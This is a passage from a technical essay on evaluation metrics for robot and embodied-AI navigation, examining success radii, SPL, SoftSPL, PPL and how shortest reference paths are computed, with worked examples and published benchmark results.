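The success radius varies widely between benchmarks. The Habitat PointGoal test used 0.2 m. Partsey and colleagues use 0.36 m, twice the radius of their robot's base. Anderson and colleagues recommended twice the robot's width, which would be 0.72 m for that robot. For ObjectGoal navigation, Batra and colleagues suggested starting with 1 m from the object's surface, which researchers could tighten as agents improved.

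Tests with written directions generally use a success radius of 3 m. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) chose this distance for agents that moved between fixed viewpoints. The radius allowed an error of about one viewpoint and was well below the minimum starting distance of 5 m from the goal. Later versions of the test have no fixed viewpoints because the agent moves continuously, but they still use the 3 m radius.

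*Ask to Evolve* uses success radii of 3 m, 1 m, 0.25 m and 0.1 m for different benchmarks. The 0.1 m radius is less strict than it looks because it is measured from an accepted viewpoint, which can itself be 1 m from the object under Batra and colleagues' rules. Some papers leave the radius unclear. *WMNav* (2025), for example, gives it as both 1.0 and 0.1 m in the same sentence.

If $d_i$ is the agent's distance from the goal when it stops and $\tau$ is the success radius, SPL is

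$$\text{SPL}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i\le\tau} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the path ratio. A larger radius adds episodes to the sum and never removes any, so SPL can only rise or stay the same. How fast it rises depends on how many stops lie just outside the old radius. An evaluator who has saved the final distances and path ratios can calculate SPL for any radius without running the agent again, so there is little excuse for leaving out the sweep over radii that Anderson and colleagues recommended.

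In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one person controlled the simulated robot in 100 ObjectGoal episodes from HM3D v1. The success rate was 43% with a radius of 0.1 m, 79% with 0.25 m and 85% with 1 m. It was 97% when they also counted stops from which the object was visible. The 43% figure probably understates how often the person found the object.

The success criterion can also change how agents compare. On Matterport3D, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had a success rate of 53% with the 1 m radius, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 46%. When stops with the object in view also counted, both had 74%. GPT-5.5 apparently found objects as often as Haiku 5.5 did but more often stopped outside the 1 m radius.

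A large radius makes the path ratio more lenient too. In PointGoal tests and tests with written directions, the shortest path usually runs all the way to the goal, but the agent may stop at the edge of the radius. If the goal is 5 m away and the radius is 3 m, an agent needs to walk only 2 m to succeed. It could add a 3 m detour and still get a path ratio of 1.

### The case for a strict test

The main defence of the strict test is that a robot hasn't finished the task if it reaches the goal without recognising that it has arrived. Anderson and colleagues' stop action rests on the same reasoning. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) shows how much this requirement can matter. The model followed written directions in 50 episodes and ended 26 of them within 3 m of the goal, for a reported success rate of 52%. In eight of those 26, it had run out of actions. One of the eight ended 0.68 m from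 the goal while the model was still issuing commands to move forward. If success requires an accepted stop, the rate is 36%.

Batra and colleagues also say that the radius should depend on the robot's size and reach, because a robot usually looks for an object in order to do something with it, such as opening a refrigerator. A robot with a 1 m arm that stops 1.5 m from the refrigerator can't open it. Declaring arrival too early could be worse than not declaring it, because the software that controls the arm would take over and make it reach for a door that is too far away.

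Recognizing an object from a distance is also easier than reaching it. *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026) tests a drone that searches for objects. Only 42.36% of the episodes the drone ended with a stop action were successes, partly because it could recognize the target with high confidence while still outside the success radius. Zhou and colleagues found that the target was visible in 39 of 63 ObjectGoal failures by Opus 5.5, according to a model-based review that no person checked. They caution that seeing the target doesn't prove that the agent approached it successfully. An agent might see a chair through a window without knowing how to reach it.

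These reasons strongly support requiring a stop action and setting a radius that suits the robot's job, but they give weaker support for treating all failures alike. With a 3 m radius, a robot that stops 3.04 m from its destination fails and one that stops at 2.96 m succeeds, though both understand their situation about equally well. A 3 m radius is also well beyond arm's reach.

Researchers can keep the strict test and still find out whether an agent fails to reach the goal or fails to stop there. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* also reports the success rate under an oracle stopping rule, which counts an episode as a success if the agent came within the success radius of the goal at any point. In Zhou and colleagues' R2R-CE tests, this rule raises Haiku 5.5's success rate from 49.0% to 58.3%, but Opus 5.5's only from 82.3% to 84.7%. Haiku 5.5 would therefore gain more from better stopping,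 though in most of its failures it never came within 3 m of the goal.

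## SoftSPL: replacing success with progress towards the goal

SoftSPL gives an agent credit for getting closer to the goal even if it never arrives. It keeps the path ratio from SPL but replaces the success factor with the fraction of the initial distance that the agent closed. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, define the score of one episode as

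$$\text{SoftSPL}_i = \left(1-\frac{d_i}{D_i}\right)\times\frac{\ell_i}{\max(\ell_i,\,p_i)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the geodesic distance to the goal at the start of the episode, and $d_i$ is the distance at the end. As before, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_i$ is the length of the path travelled. The score for a whole test is again the mean over episodes. The formula does not use a success radius.

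In PointGoal navigation, $D_i$ and $\ell_i$ are the same length, so they cancel:

$$\text{SoftSPL}_i = \frac{\ell_i-d_i}{\max(\ell_i,\,p_i)}$$

The numerator is how many metres closer to the goal the agent got. This shorter form makes most of the metric's oddities easier to see.

### A near miss under both scores

Datta and colleagues studied PointGoal agents without a GPS and compass, because real robots lack such precise sensors indoors. Their agent received the goal's coordinates only at the start. After every action, it compared two successive depth images, estimated how far it had moved and turned, and added up these estimates to track its position. Small errors accumulate, so the agent may stop at the goal's estimated position, short of the real one. In one example, the agent closely follows the shortest path but stops too early, at the edge of the success zone, and gets an SPL of 0.

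Suppose the goal is 5 m away, the success radius is 0.2 m, and the agent stops 0.3 m from the goal after travelling 6 m. The table compares this episode with one in which the agent takes one more 0.25 m step straight towards the goal.

| | Stops early | Takes one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance | 0.30 m | 0.05 m |
| Travelled length | 6.00 m | 6.25 m |
| SPL | 0 | 0.80 |
| SoftSPL | 0.78 | 0.79 |

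The extra step raises SPL by 0.80 and SoftSPL by 0.01. Because SoftSPL changes so little when the agent stops slightly earlier or later, it should also vary less between repeated tests. Partsey and colleagues ran each of their PointGoal agents four times with different random seeds. For their weakest agent, SPL varied by about 1.0 percentage point and SoftSPL by 0.3.

### When the agent ends up farther away

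Datta and colleagues let the progress factor go negative when an agent finishes farther from the goal than it started. An episode's score still cannot fall below −1, because an agent that walks $p$ metres can increase its distance from the goal by at most $p$ metres.

When the score is negative, the path ratio, which should penalize long routes, raises their scores instead. Suppose the goal is 5 m away and the agent ends up 8 m away. If it walked 3 m in exactly the wrong direction, it scores −3/5, or −0.6. If it wandered for 20 m before ending up at the same spot, it scores −3/20, or −0.15.

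Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Teledrive*, a paper on a remotely operated robot for caregivers, use a version without this problem. They write the progress factor as

$$1-\frac{d_i}{\max(\ell_i,\,d_i)}$$

When the final distance is larger than the shortest length, the fraction equals 1 and progress is 0. Both agents in the example above would score 0, as would an agent that never moved. SoftSPL then gives these failures the same score, although it was meant to fix this problem in SPL.

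Setting negative scores to zero, as *Teledrive* does, also raises averages. Suppose an agent moves at random in two episodes with goals 10 m away. It ends 1 m closer in one and 1 m farther away in the other, and it travels less than 10 m in both. The original formula gives 0.1 and −0.1, for a mean of 0, while the *Teledrive* version gives a mean of 0.05. An agent can therefore average above zero without tending to approach the goal. In Banerjee and colleagues' object-search test, an agent that moved at random succeeded in 0.6% of episodes and had a SoftSPL of 0.036, and the floor at zero may account for part of that score. The floor matters little for good agents, which seldom end up farther from the goal than they started.

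AI Habitat's documentation page for its SoftSPL implementation describes the progress factor as "1 - (ratio of distance covered to target)". Taken literally, this would give 0 to an agent that covered the whole distance, so the ratio presumably refers to the remaining distance. The description has no rule for negative progress, which occurs when an agent ends farther from the goal than it started. A paper that reports SoftSPL for weak agents should therefore state which version it used.

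### What the score revealed about agents without GPS

Datta and colleagues tested their agents in Habitat on 994 validation episodes in 14 Gibson buildings, with a success radius of 0.2 m. In one set of tests, the agents moved exactly as commanded. In the other, the simulator added movement errors modelled on measurements of a real robot. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Movement | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL | Mean final distance |
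|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect localization | exact | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.39 m |
| Learned position estimates | exact | 53.5% | 0.508 | 0.813 | 0.96 m |
| Classical planner | exact | 70.8% | 0.478 | 0.584 | 1.18 m |
| No localization | exact | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.57 m |
| Perfect localization | noisy | 92.4% | 0.650 | 0.671 | 0.27 m |
| Learned position estimates | noisy | 6.0% | 0.047 | 0.576 | 1.84 m |
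| Classical planner | noisy | 70.0% | 0.267 | 0.301 | 1.75 m |

When the agent's movements are exact, removing its position sensor lowers SPL from 0.866 to 0.096, but SoftSPL only from 0.865 to 0.726. Datta and colleagues conclude that the agent still navigates reasonably well without localization and only fails to reach the exact goal location.

This seems a little generous given the final distances. The agent without localization stopped 1.57 m from the goal on average, almost eight times the success radius. A few very bad episodes could account for much of that average, but the typical failure probably ended farther from the goal than the one in the example above.

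In *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021) suggest that SPL can be understood as measuring how well an agent keeps track of its own position, and SoftSPL as measuring its navigation policy, the part that chooses its movements. An agent must know when it is at the goal to get an SPL above zero, but it can get a good SoftSPL by taking a direct route towards the goal and stopping near it.

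The agent learned to predict its own position and movement as side tasks. When trained without these tasks, agents scored more than 45 points lower on SPL but still did quite well on SoftSPL. This would be expected if the side tasks mainly taught the agent where it was.

Partsey and colleagues' experiment is an even cleaner test, because only the position estimates improved and the policy stayed the same. SPL rose by 24.7 points, but SoftSPL rose by only 3.8. A score that depended on the policy alone would not have changed at all, and SoftSPL came fairly close to that. The experiment also supports the diagnosis by Datta and colleagues, who took a high SoftSPL with a low SPL as a sign that localization was the weak part. Better localization did make the agent succeed far more often.

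The other half of the interpretation, that SPL measures self-localization, is less convincing. Partsey and colleagues also ran the same policy with perfect localization in two sets of buildings, and SPL was 79.8% in Gibson and 71.8% in Matterport3D. Since the agent always knew its position, the 8-point difference must have another cause, such as larger or less familiar buildings. SPL depends on localization, the policy and the buildings, so it looks like a test of localization only when localization is the weakest part of the agent.

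In this case, SPL showed the improvement more clearly than SoftSPL, even though SoftSPL was less noisy. SPL rose by 24.7 points, about 25 times its variation between repeated runs, while SoftSPL rose by 3.8 points, about 13 times its variation. Because SoftSPL depends little on where the agent stops, it changes little when the agent gets better at stopping.

SoftSPL has no success radius, which helps when researchers compare papers that use different ones. Grande and colleagues report a success rate of 75% with exact movement, against 53.5% for Datta and colleagues' agent. However, they give their success radius as 0.36 m, while Datta and colleagues used 0.2 m, so part of the gain may come from the larger radius. On SoftSPL, Datta and colleagues' older agent scored slightly higher, at 81.3% against 78.6%.

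### When a high SoftSPL goes with a low success rate

With noisy movement, SPL and SoftSPL rank the classical planner and the learned agent in opposite orders. The planner builds a map from depth images, estimates its position with a standard landmark-tracking program, and computes a route. It succeeded in 70% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.267 and a SoftSPL of 0.301. The learned agent succeeded in 6%, with an SPL of 0.047 and a SoftSPL of 0.576. The planner is the better choice for tasks such as delivery, where the robot must reach the goal.

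The planner does badly on SoftSPL because its routes are long. Its mean path ratio in successful episodes was 0.267/0.700, or 0.38. A successful episode can't score more than its path ratio under SoftSPL, so even if the planner had succeeded every time with routes like these, it would have scored at most 0.38. That is still far below the learned agent's score, although the learned agent rarely reaches the goal.

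Datta and colleagues blame the planner's hand-written rules, especially one that makes it take a random action about one time in ten to avoid getting stuck. The rules are probably only part of the explanation, because the planner also followed them when movement was exact, and its mean path ratio was then 0.68. The movement errors, or the planner's way of coping with them, must account for much of the rest.

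The ranking is also odd with exact movement. The agent without localization had a higher SoftSPL than the planner, even though it succeeded in one episode in ten and the planner succeeded in seven out of ten.

AI Habitat's 2020 PointGoal leaderboard shows similar reversals. The team DAN had a success rate of 25% and a SoftSPL of 0.24, while cogmodel_team had 1% and 0.33. The entry by Datta and colleagues came second on SPL but had the highest SoftSPL, 0.60. It also had the smallest mean final distance to the goal, 1.82 m against 2.29 m for the winner, so in that comparison the higher SoftSPL went with ending closer to the goal.

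Later results for the same competition, which Grande and colleagues tabulate, make SoftSPL harder to defend. Differentiable SLAM-net, which builds a map and tracks its position on it, succeeded in 64.5% of episodes and stopped an average of 0.69 m from the goal. Datta and colleagues' agent succeeded in 15.7% and stopped an average of 2.23 m away, but had the higher SoftSPL, 58.6% against 52.1%.

These disagreements become less common as agents improve. Partsey and colleagues list four entries from the 2021 competition, with success rates from 65% to 94%, and SPL and SoftSPL rank them in the same order. SoftSPL is most likely to mislead when most episodes fail, which is the situation Datta and colleagues designed it for.

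### Three faults that follow from the formula

The next three faults are inferences from the formula and not findings of Datta and colleagues.

Under SoftSPL, a successful agent scores below 1 unless it stops exactly on the goal. An agent that takes a perfect route and stops 0.2 m from the goal, at the edge of the Habitat success radius, scores 0.98 if the goal was initially 10 m away, but only 0.80 if it was 1 m away. SPL gives it 1 in both cases. With the 3 m radius common in tests with written directions, an agent could succeed by walking 2 m straight towards a goal 5 m away and get a SoftSPL of 0.4.

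This probably explains why SoftSPL can be lower than SPL even though it is more lenient. With perfect localization, Partsey and colleagues' agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes and had an SPL of 79.8% and a SoftSPL of 77.0%. It stopped 0.16 m from the goal on average, which on paths of about 5 m would lower the score by roughly the observed amount. SoftSPL takes off this amount even though the task accepts any point within the radius and so gives the agent no reason to stop closer to the goal, and the loss falls mostly on short episodes. One could still argue that an agent should lose something for stopping off-centre. Grande and colleagues found that agents tended to stop along the edge of the success zone, and they changed the training reward to draw them further in.

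The second fault is that an agent can score as high by stopping short of the goal as by reaching it. If the goal is 10 m away and the agent walks 5 m along the shortest path and stops, its progress is 0.5 and its path ratio is 1. If it reaches the goal after travelling 20 m, its progress is 1 and its path ratio is 0.5. SoftSPL gives both episodes 0.5, while SPL gives 0 to the first and 0.5 to the second. An agent that always stopped halfway along the shortest path would have a SoftSPL of 0.5 and a success rate of zero. The working group's remark that an SPL of 0.5 is good therefore does not apply to SoftSPL.

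Third, a failing agent can wander some distance without lowering its score. The path ratio stays at 1 until the travelled length exceeds the shortest length, however far from the goal the agent stops. If the goal is 10 m away, an agent that walks 3 m along the shortest path and stops scores 0.3, and so does one that walks back and forth for 10 m before stopping at the same place. An agent that stops on the shortest path, $d$ metres from the goal, can walk up to $d$ extra metres without lowering its score, so the earlier it stops, the more it can wander.

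Changing the denominator to $p_i + d_i$, the travelled length plus the distance still to go, would fix this. The direct agent would score 3/(3+7), or 0.30, and the wandering agent 3/(10+7), or 0.18. But an agent that walked halfway and gave up would still score 0.5.

### Progress in object search

In PointGoal navigation, an agent that ends up closer to the goal has usually done something right. In ObjectGoal navigation, it may have got closer by luck, because it does not know where the goal is.

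Suppose an agent stands between two rooms and has to find a refrigerator 6 m away in the room on the left. It searches the room on the right first, which is reasonable if it can't see into either, and runs out of actions 5 m inside. It is now 11 m from the refrigerator, so its progress is −0.83 under the original formula and 0 in the *Teledrive* version. Another agent that takes a single step to the left and stops gets a small positive score, even though it has learned almost nothing while the first agent has ruled out a whole room. A measure of the new floor area an agent has seen, such as the one in NavVerse, better reflects progress in a search.

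Progress is also harder to measure when the scene contains several objects of the same kind. Suppose an agent starts 3 m from one chair but stops beside another one 12 m away. The episode is a success, but the agent's progress could be negative if the evaluator keeps measuring distance to the first chair. The evaluator has to measure the final distance to whichever chair is nearest when the agent stops. Under that rule, an agent can also make progress by leaving one chair and happening to stop near another.

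Partial credit adds little to the scores of some search agents. Banerjee and colleagues tested an agent that always heads for the boundary of the area it has explored. It found the object in 59.8% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.370 and a SoftSPL of 0.389. Datta and colleagues' PointGoal agent had a similar success rate with exact movement, but its SoftSPL was 0.305 higher than its SPL. Unsuccessful searches probably earn little partial credit because they tend to be long and to end in an arbitrary place, which makes both factors in SoftSPL small.

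On AI Habitat's 2020 ObjectGoal leaderboard, the winning team, Arnold, found the object in 25% of episodes and finished 6.33 m from it on average. The runner-up, whose method was called "Memoryless Wanderer", found it in 19% and finished 6.91 m away. Both had an SPL of 0.10, but the runner-up had the higher SoftSPL, at 0.22 against 0.18. Its routes were probably shorter, since dividing SPL by the success rate gives a mean path ratio of 0.53, against 0.40 for Arnold.

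### Progress weighted by path length

When an agent has several goals, an evaluator can give partial credit by counting the goals it reached. *MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020) places coloured cylinders in scanned buildings and has the agent find one, two or three of them in a fixed order. The agent must declare when it has found each cylinder. The episode ends if the agent makes a declaration in the wrong place or uses up 2,500 actions.

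They score the agents by progress weighted by path length (PPL). If the agent finds $k$ of $m$ objects, the score of the episode is

$$\text{PPL} = \frac{k}{m}\times\frac{L_k}{\max(L_k,\,p)}$$

where $L_k$ is the shortest length from the start through the $k$ objects it found, in order, and $p$ is the total length it travelled. Unlike SoftSPL, PPL compares the agent's path only with the distance to what it actually found, so a failing agent doesn't get free metres for the part of the route it never completed.

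Wani and colleagues compute one ratio for the whole path instead of averaging the ratios of its legs, which would give short legs too much weight. Suppose an agent finds two objects, where the shortest paths for the two legs are 2 m and 20 m, and each leg includes a detour that adds 2 m. The ratios for the legs are 0.50 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.70. The ratio for the whole path is 22/26, or 0.85.

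With a single object, PPL is the same as SPL, so an agent that stops just outside the goal radius still scores zero. In a task with several objects, PPL gives no partial credit for getting close to an object without reaching it.

PPL makes weak agents easier to compare. In the three-object test, an agent without a map completed 10% of the episodes and had an SPL of 4% and a PPL of 14%. An agent that moved at random but got help declaring its finds had an SPL of 1% and a PPL of 4%. Apart from ties, SPL and PPL ranked all twelve agents in this test in the same order. PPL avoided the reversals that SoftSPL produced in Datta and colleagues' experiment, probably because an agent has to complete part of the task to score above zero.

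However, PPL can discourage an agent from continuing. Suppose the legs to three objects are 4, 6 and 10 m long, and the agent has found the first two after travelling 12 m. If it gives up now, it scores 2/3 × 10/12, or 0.56. If it travels another 18 m, it scores 20/30, or 0.67, if it finds the third object, but only 2/3 × 10/30, or 0.22, if it doesn't. An agent trying to maximize PPL should therefore look for the third object only if it has at least a 75% chance of finding it. Under SPL, it would lose nothing by continuing, because it scores 0 unless it finds all three.

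## How the shortest path is computed and why the score depends on it

To find the shortest length $\ell$ used in SPL, the evaluator runs a planner that searches a complete map of the building for the shortest route, called the reference path. Two planners can return different lengths for the same start and goal, so changing the planner can change an agent's score even if the agent takes the same path.

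### Grids, meshes and the width of the robot

Researchers have used several kinds of planner. Anderson and colleagues divided the floor into tiles to check that the agent could get from each start to its goal. *GSplatVNM* (2025), which tests robots that must reach the place shown in a photograph, runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the simulator's map of traversable floor. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, mention A* on a navigation mesh as the easy way to find shortest paths in a simulator. Both algorithms can find the exact shortest route through a network of connected points, so most of the error comes from the network, which may leave out routes the robot could take.

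On a grid, a route can only go from one cell to a neighbouring one. If the allowed directions are an angle $\alpha$ apart, the worst case is a goal halfway between two of them, and the planner then overstates the open-floor distance by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\alpha/2)}$$

The factor is 1.41 for four directions, which are 90° apart, and 1.08 for eight, which are 45° apart. The table applies this to the goal from the first example, 5 m north and 3 m west across an empty room.

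| Directions the planner allows | Reference length | Excess for this goal | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5.83 m | 0% | 0% |
| Eight | 6.24 m | 7% | 8% |
| Four | 8.00 m | 37% | 41% |

A finer grid doesn't reduce the error, because a staircase of 1 cm steps to this goal is still 8 m long. A constant factor can't correct the scores either, because the error is zero for a goal due north and largest for one on the diagonal. A four-direction planner is the right choice only when the agent is also limited to those four directions.

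The same formula applies to the agent's own movements. An agent that turns in 30° steps may have to travel up to 3.5% farther than the straight line, and one that turns in 10° steps up to 0.4% farther. *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that had the full map and followed the shortest path to the nearest goal object, using 0.25 m steps and 30° turns. It succeeded in every episode but had an SPL of only 94.9%, presumably because it couldn't follow a smooth route with such coarse actions.

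The robot's assumed radius usually has little effect on the length of the shortest path, but occasionally the effect is large. In the earlier example of a goal behind a thin wall, with the nearest doorway 4 m along it, the shortest path around the door frame is about 8.35 m for a robot with a radius of 0.10 m and about 8.59 m for one with a radius of 0.18 m. But if the doorway is only 0.3 m wide, the larger robot can't fit through and has to use the next one, which may be twice as far away. An evaluator who scored the larger robot on the smaller one's map would then give it about 0.5 for taking the shortest route it can.

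Errors in the map can also change the computed shortest path. Yokoyama and colleagues used only building scans that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 and that were free of faults such as cracks in the floor. A crack across a corridor could make the planner route the path through another room. If the simulator confines the agent to the same mesh, the agent has to make the same detour, so the path ratio is still fair even though the distance is wrong for the real building. On a physical robot, a map error affects only the planner.

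Finally, the evaluator has to choose where the reference path ends. In PointGoal navigation, Anderson and colleagues measure $\ell$ to the goal. For ObjectGoal navigation, Batra and colleagues define a success zone that contains every spot within 1 m of the object's surface where the robot can stand and a camera could see the object. The reference path runs to the closest point of this zone. In the 2020 competition, the organizers found the zone by testing points on a floor grid spaced half the robot's radius apart, so the rounding error was a few centimetres.

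Other papers are less specific. *FOM-Nav* (2025) uses the distance to "the closest target object", and Mirghasemi and Taheri use the shortest feasible path to the target under each evaluation setting. The choice of endpoint can affect the score more than the grid does. Suppose a chair is 6 m away, its success zone begins at 5 m, and the agent stops after travelling 5.5 m. The path ratio is 0.91 if the reference path ends at the edge of the zone and 1 if it ends at the chair.

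### What the cap hides

The $\max(p, \ell)$ term caps the path ratio at 1. Without it, an agent could score above 1 by stopping short of the goal. Anderson and colleagues accept a stop within 0.4 m of the goal for their standard robot, and their episodes start as little as 1 m away. An agent could finish a 1 m episode in 0.6 m and, without the cap, score 1/0.6, or 1.67. The excess would offset about two-thirds of the loss from a failed episode. The cap also limits the error from a bad planner, since an overlong reference path can't raise a score above 1.

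The disadvantage is that an evaluator who sees a ratio of 1 can't tell whether the route was perfect or the reference was faulty. The agent's path may be shorter than $\ell$ because the planner missed a better route, because the agent stopped inside the success radius, or because the simulator let it clip the corner of a table. In all of these cases, the agent can also make a detour without lowering its score, as long as its path is no longer than $\ell$. With the four-direction planner, an agent that walks 8 m to the goal in the empty room gets 1, although it walked 37% farther than necessary.

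Evaluators can detect many of these errors from data they already have. If the agent travels $p$ and stops $d$ from the goal, then someone could reach the goal by following the agent's path and walking the remaining distance. The true shortest length therefore can't exceed $p + d$, and any episode with

$$p + d < \ell$$

has an error in the planner, the map or the simulator. In the first example, the direct agent travelled 5.75 m and stopped 0.13 m from the goal, for a total of 5.88 m. This is consistent with the true shortest length of 5.83 m but not with the four-direction planner's 8 m. SPL is 1 with either reference, so the score alone would not reveal the problem. Papers could easily report how often the cap applied and how many episodes failed this check.

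### Getting a reference path for a real robot

A real apartment has no ready-made navigation mesh. When Yokoyama and colleagues tested two agents on a small wheeled robot, they used the Hector SLAM program to turn its laser scans into a floor plan and the RRT* planner to search that plan for the shortest path.

RRT* picks random points on the free floor and connects them into a tree that grows from the start. It joins each new point to the nearby branch that gives the shortest route from the start, then reroutes neighbouring points through the new one wherever that shortens their paths. The best route approaches the true shortest path as the number of points grows without limit, but after any finite number it is usually a little too long, which raises SPL. Errors in the floor plan can make the reference path too long or too short. A flat scan may show the legs of a table but not its top,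 and the planner may then send the reference path under the table, where the robot doesn't fit. That would make the reference too short and lower the score.

The published figures show how much such errors would matter. In one of the two test episodes, a point-turn agent, which must halt to turn, travelled 5.59 m on average and had an SPL of 0.884. A unicycle agent, which can drive curves, travelled 5.78 m and had an SPL of 0.855. Both results imply a reference length of about 4.94 m. If RRT* had overstated the true length by 5%, the correct scores would be 0.84 and 0.81. The ranking would stay the same because both agents share the reference length. But a planner that returned 5.78 m or more would have given both agents an SPL of 1.

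Comparisons between agents on the same episodes are therefore fairly robust to moderate errors in the reference path length. Comparisons between a simulated and a physical test are less robust, because the two reference lengths usually come from different planners and maps.

### Which object the reference leads to

The ObjectGoal reference path leads to the object nearest the start, so an agent can lose points for a sensible choice. Suppose an agent has to find a chair. One chair is 2 m away around a corner, and another is in plain view at the end of an 8 m hallway. The agent walks straight to the chair it can see and gets a path ratio of 0.25. It had no way of knowing about the nearer chair, and a detour to look for one might have been wasted.

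Measuring $\ell$ to the chair the agent reached would give it a score of 1. But an agent that walked past three chairs without recognizing them and went directly to a fourth might also score close to 1. Batra and colleagues' rule at least rewards agents for noticing the nearest object. An evaluator could report both scores, and the gap between them would show how often agents ended up at a more distant object.

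The reference path also depends on the labels in the scanned building. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *StopWatch* that agents failed at valid goals because the scan used another word, such as "sofa" for a couch. They merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes, checked the episodes by hand, and discarded 23% of one HM3D test set because of missing or wrong labels. With these corrections and a new visibility rule, their own agent's success rate on that set rose from 53.9% to 69.6%.

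Their repairs concern how success is judged, but the same labels also determine where the reference path ends. If the scan wrongly labels a stool 2 m away as a chair and the nearest real chair is 6 m away, an agent that walks straight to the real chair can score at most 2/6, or 0.33.

### Comparing a searcher with someone who has a map

A more serious objection is that an agent that has to search can't plan the reference path. Suppose four corridors lead from the start, each 5 m long and ending in a closed room. One room contains a refrigerator, and the agent has no information about which one. It finds the refrigerator after 5, 15, 25 or 35 m, depending on whether it picks the right room first, second, third or last. The path ratios are 1, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14, which average 0.42. This is the highest expected SPL any agent can achieve here, even if it searches perfectly.

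Mathematicians have studied this comparison for decades. *Online Searching with Turn Cost* describes the competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio between a searcher's travel time and the time she would have needed had she known the hiding place. At constant speed, this is the path ratio turned upside down. The classic problem is an object somewhere on an endless line, to the left or right of the start. A good strategy is to go 1 m right, return, go 2 m left, return, go 4 m right, and so on, doubling the distance each time. If the object is just beyond 64 m on the right, the searcher barely misses it, goes 128 m left, and comes back. Her total is

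$$2\,(1+2+4+\dots+128)+64 = 574\text{ m}$$

which is almost nine times the direct distance. As *Competitive Search in the Line and the Star with Predictions* (2023) recounts, Beck and Newman were the first to show that nine is optimal, so no strategy can guarantee less. That corresponds to a path ratio of 0.11. Houses are finite and full of clues, so the number doesn't carry over to SPL, but it does show how much of a low ratio can come from ignorance alone.

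People searching real floor plans also score far below 1. Ramrakhya and colleagues had online workers steer a simulated robot through Matterport3D buildings to find objects. On the validation episodes, the workers succeeded 93.7% of the time, with an SPL of 42.5%. Failures account for 6.3 of the 57.5 points they lost, and longer routes for the other 51.2. In the training buildings, the workers needed 243 actions on average and saw 68% of the floor, while the program that followed shortest paths needed 67 actions and saw 33%. The on-screen instruction was only to find the object, so people might have scored higher if they had been trying to keep their routes short.

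Published results look better when compared with the human workers' score than with the theoretical maximum. *SkillNav*'s SPL of 25.5% on Matterport3D is about a quarter of the maximum but 60% of the workers' score. Its mean path ratio of 0.53 is higher than the workers' 0.45, but it solved only about half of the episodes, probably the easier ones.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the two kinds of route. An agent trained on shortest paths succeeded in 4.4% of the validation episodes, compared with 31.6% for one trained on a similar number of steps by human searchers. Shortest paths score nearly 100% under SPL, but they were very poor examples of how to search, presumably because they never show what to do when the object isn't where the agent looks.

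*Towards Optimal Correlational Object Search* (2021) accepts the map-based reference and calls SPL stringent because it uses the object's true location. This is reasonable, since the reference is the same for every agent and doesn't depend on a search algorithm, and an agent that searches better will still tend to score higher. If the only problem were that no agent can reach 1, readers could get used to lower scores.

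The length of the shortest path affects how much each improvement counts. If a better search strategy shortens an agent's path to an object from 40 m to 30 m, the path ratio rises by 0.21 when the shortest path is 25 m, but by only 0.04 when it is 5 m.

### References that allow for exploration

Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results because they consider the shortest path an unfair reference for a search task. In an appendix, they report a variant, SPL_FE, which uses the path of a frontier explorer as the reference. A frontier explorer is a program that always heads for the edge of the area it has explored. It searches for the same object from the same start, so its path includes a realistic amount of looking around.

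*Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search* (2026) uses a similar idea as its main measure of efficiency and reports SPL beside it. The measure is the distance the agent travels before it discovers the target, divided by the distance a coverage planner needs. The planner explores the whole area without considering where the target is likely to be. A ratio below 1 means the agent found the target in a shorter distance than the planner.

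The table compares the three measures for one episode in which the shortest path is 5 m and the exploring program travels 20 m. For simplicity, it treats the frontier explorer and the coverage planner as the same program and ignores the last few steps between seeing the object and reaching it.

| Agent's path | SPL | SPL_FE | Ratio to coverage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
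| 20 m | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 m | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

If SPL_FE keeps the cap from the original formula, it gives the first two agents the same score. That is a bigger problem here than in SPL, because an agent that uses the fact that refrigerators are usually in kitchens should often beat a program that doesn't. The ratio to coverage has no cap, so it shows the advantage, but it also has no upper limit, so one very long search can dominate the mean. The mean can also mislead when no search is extreme. An agent that is twice as fast as the explorer in one episode and half as fast in the next has ratios of 0.5 and 2, and the mean of 1.25 makes it look slower than the explorer overall.

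Both measures depend on the exploring program, which may turn the right way by luck or have a better camera than the agent. Results based on different explorers aren't comparable. *VL-Explore* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that the algorithms being compared may start with different information. One of its baselines, Bug0, heads straight for the target, so it needs the target's direction, while the paper's own robot is given no information about the target's location. The paper introduces a quantity, $\varepsilon$, for the amount of information available to each algorithm.

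A simpler solution is to keep the map-based reference and include a frontier explorer as another agent in the results table, as *Teledrive* did. Readers can then see how much of a low SPL comes from the need to search, and the scores remain comparable with older scores computed with the same planner and episodes.

### When the instructions prescribe the route

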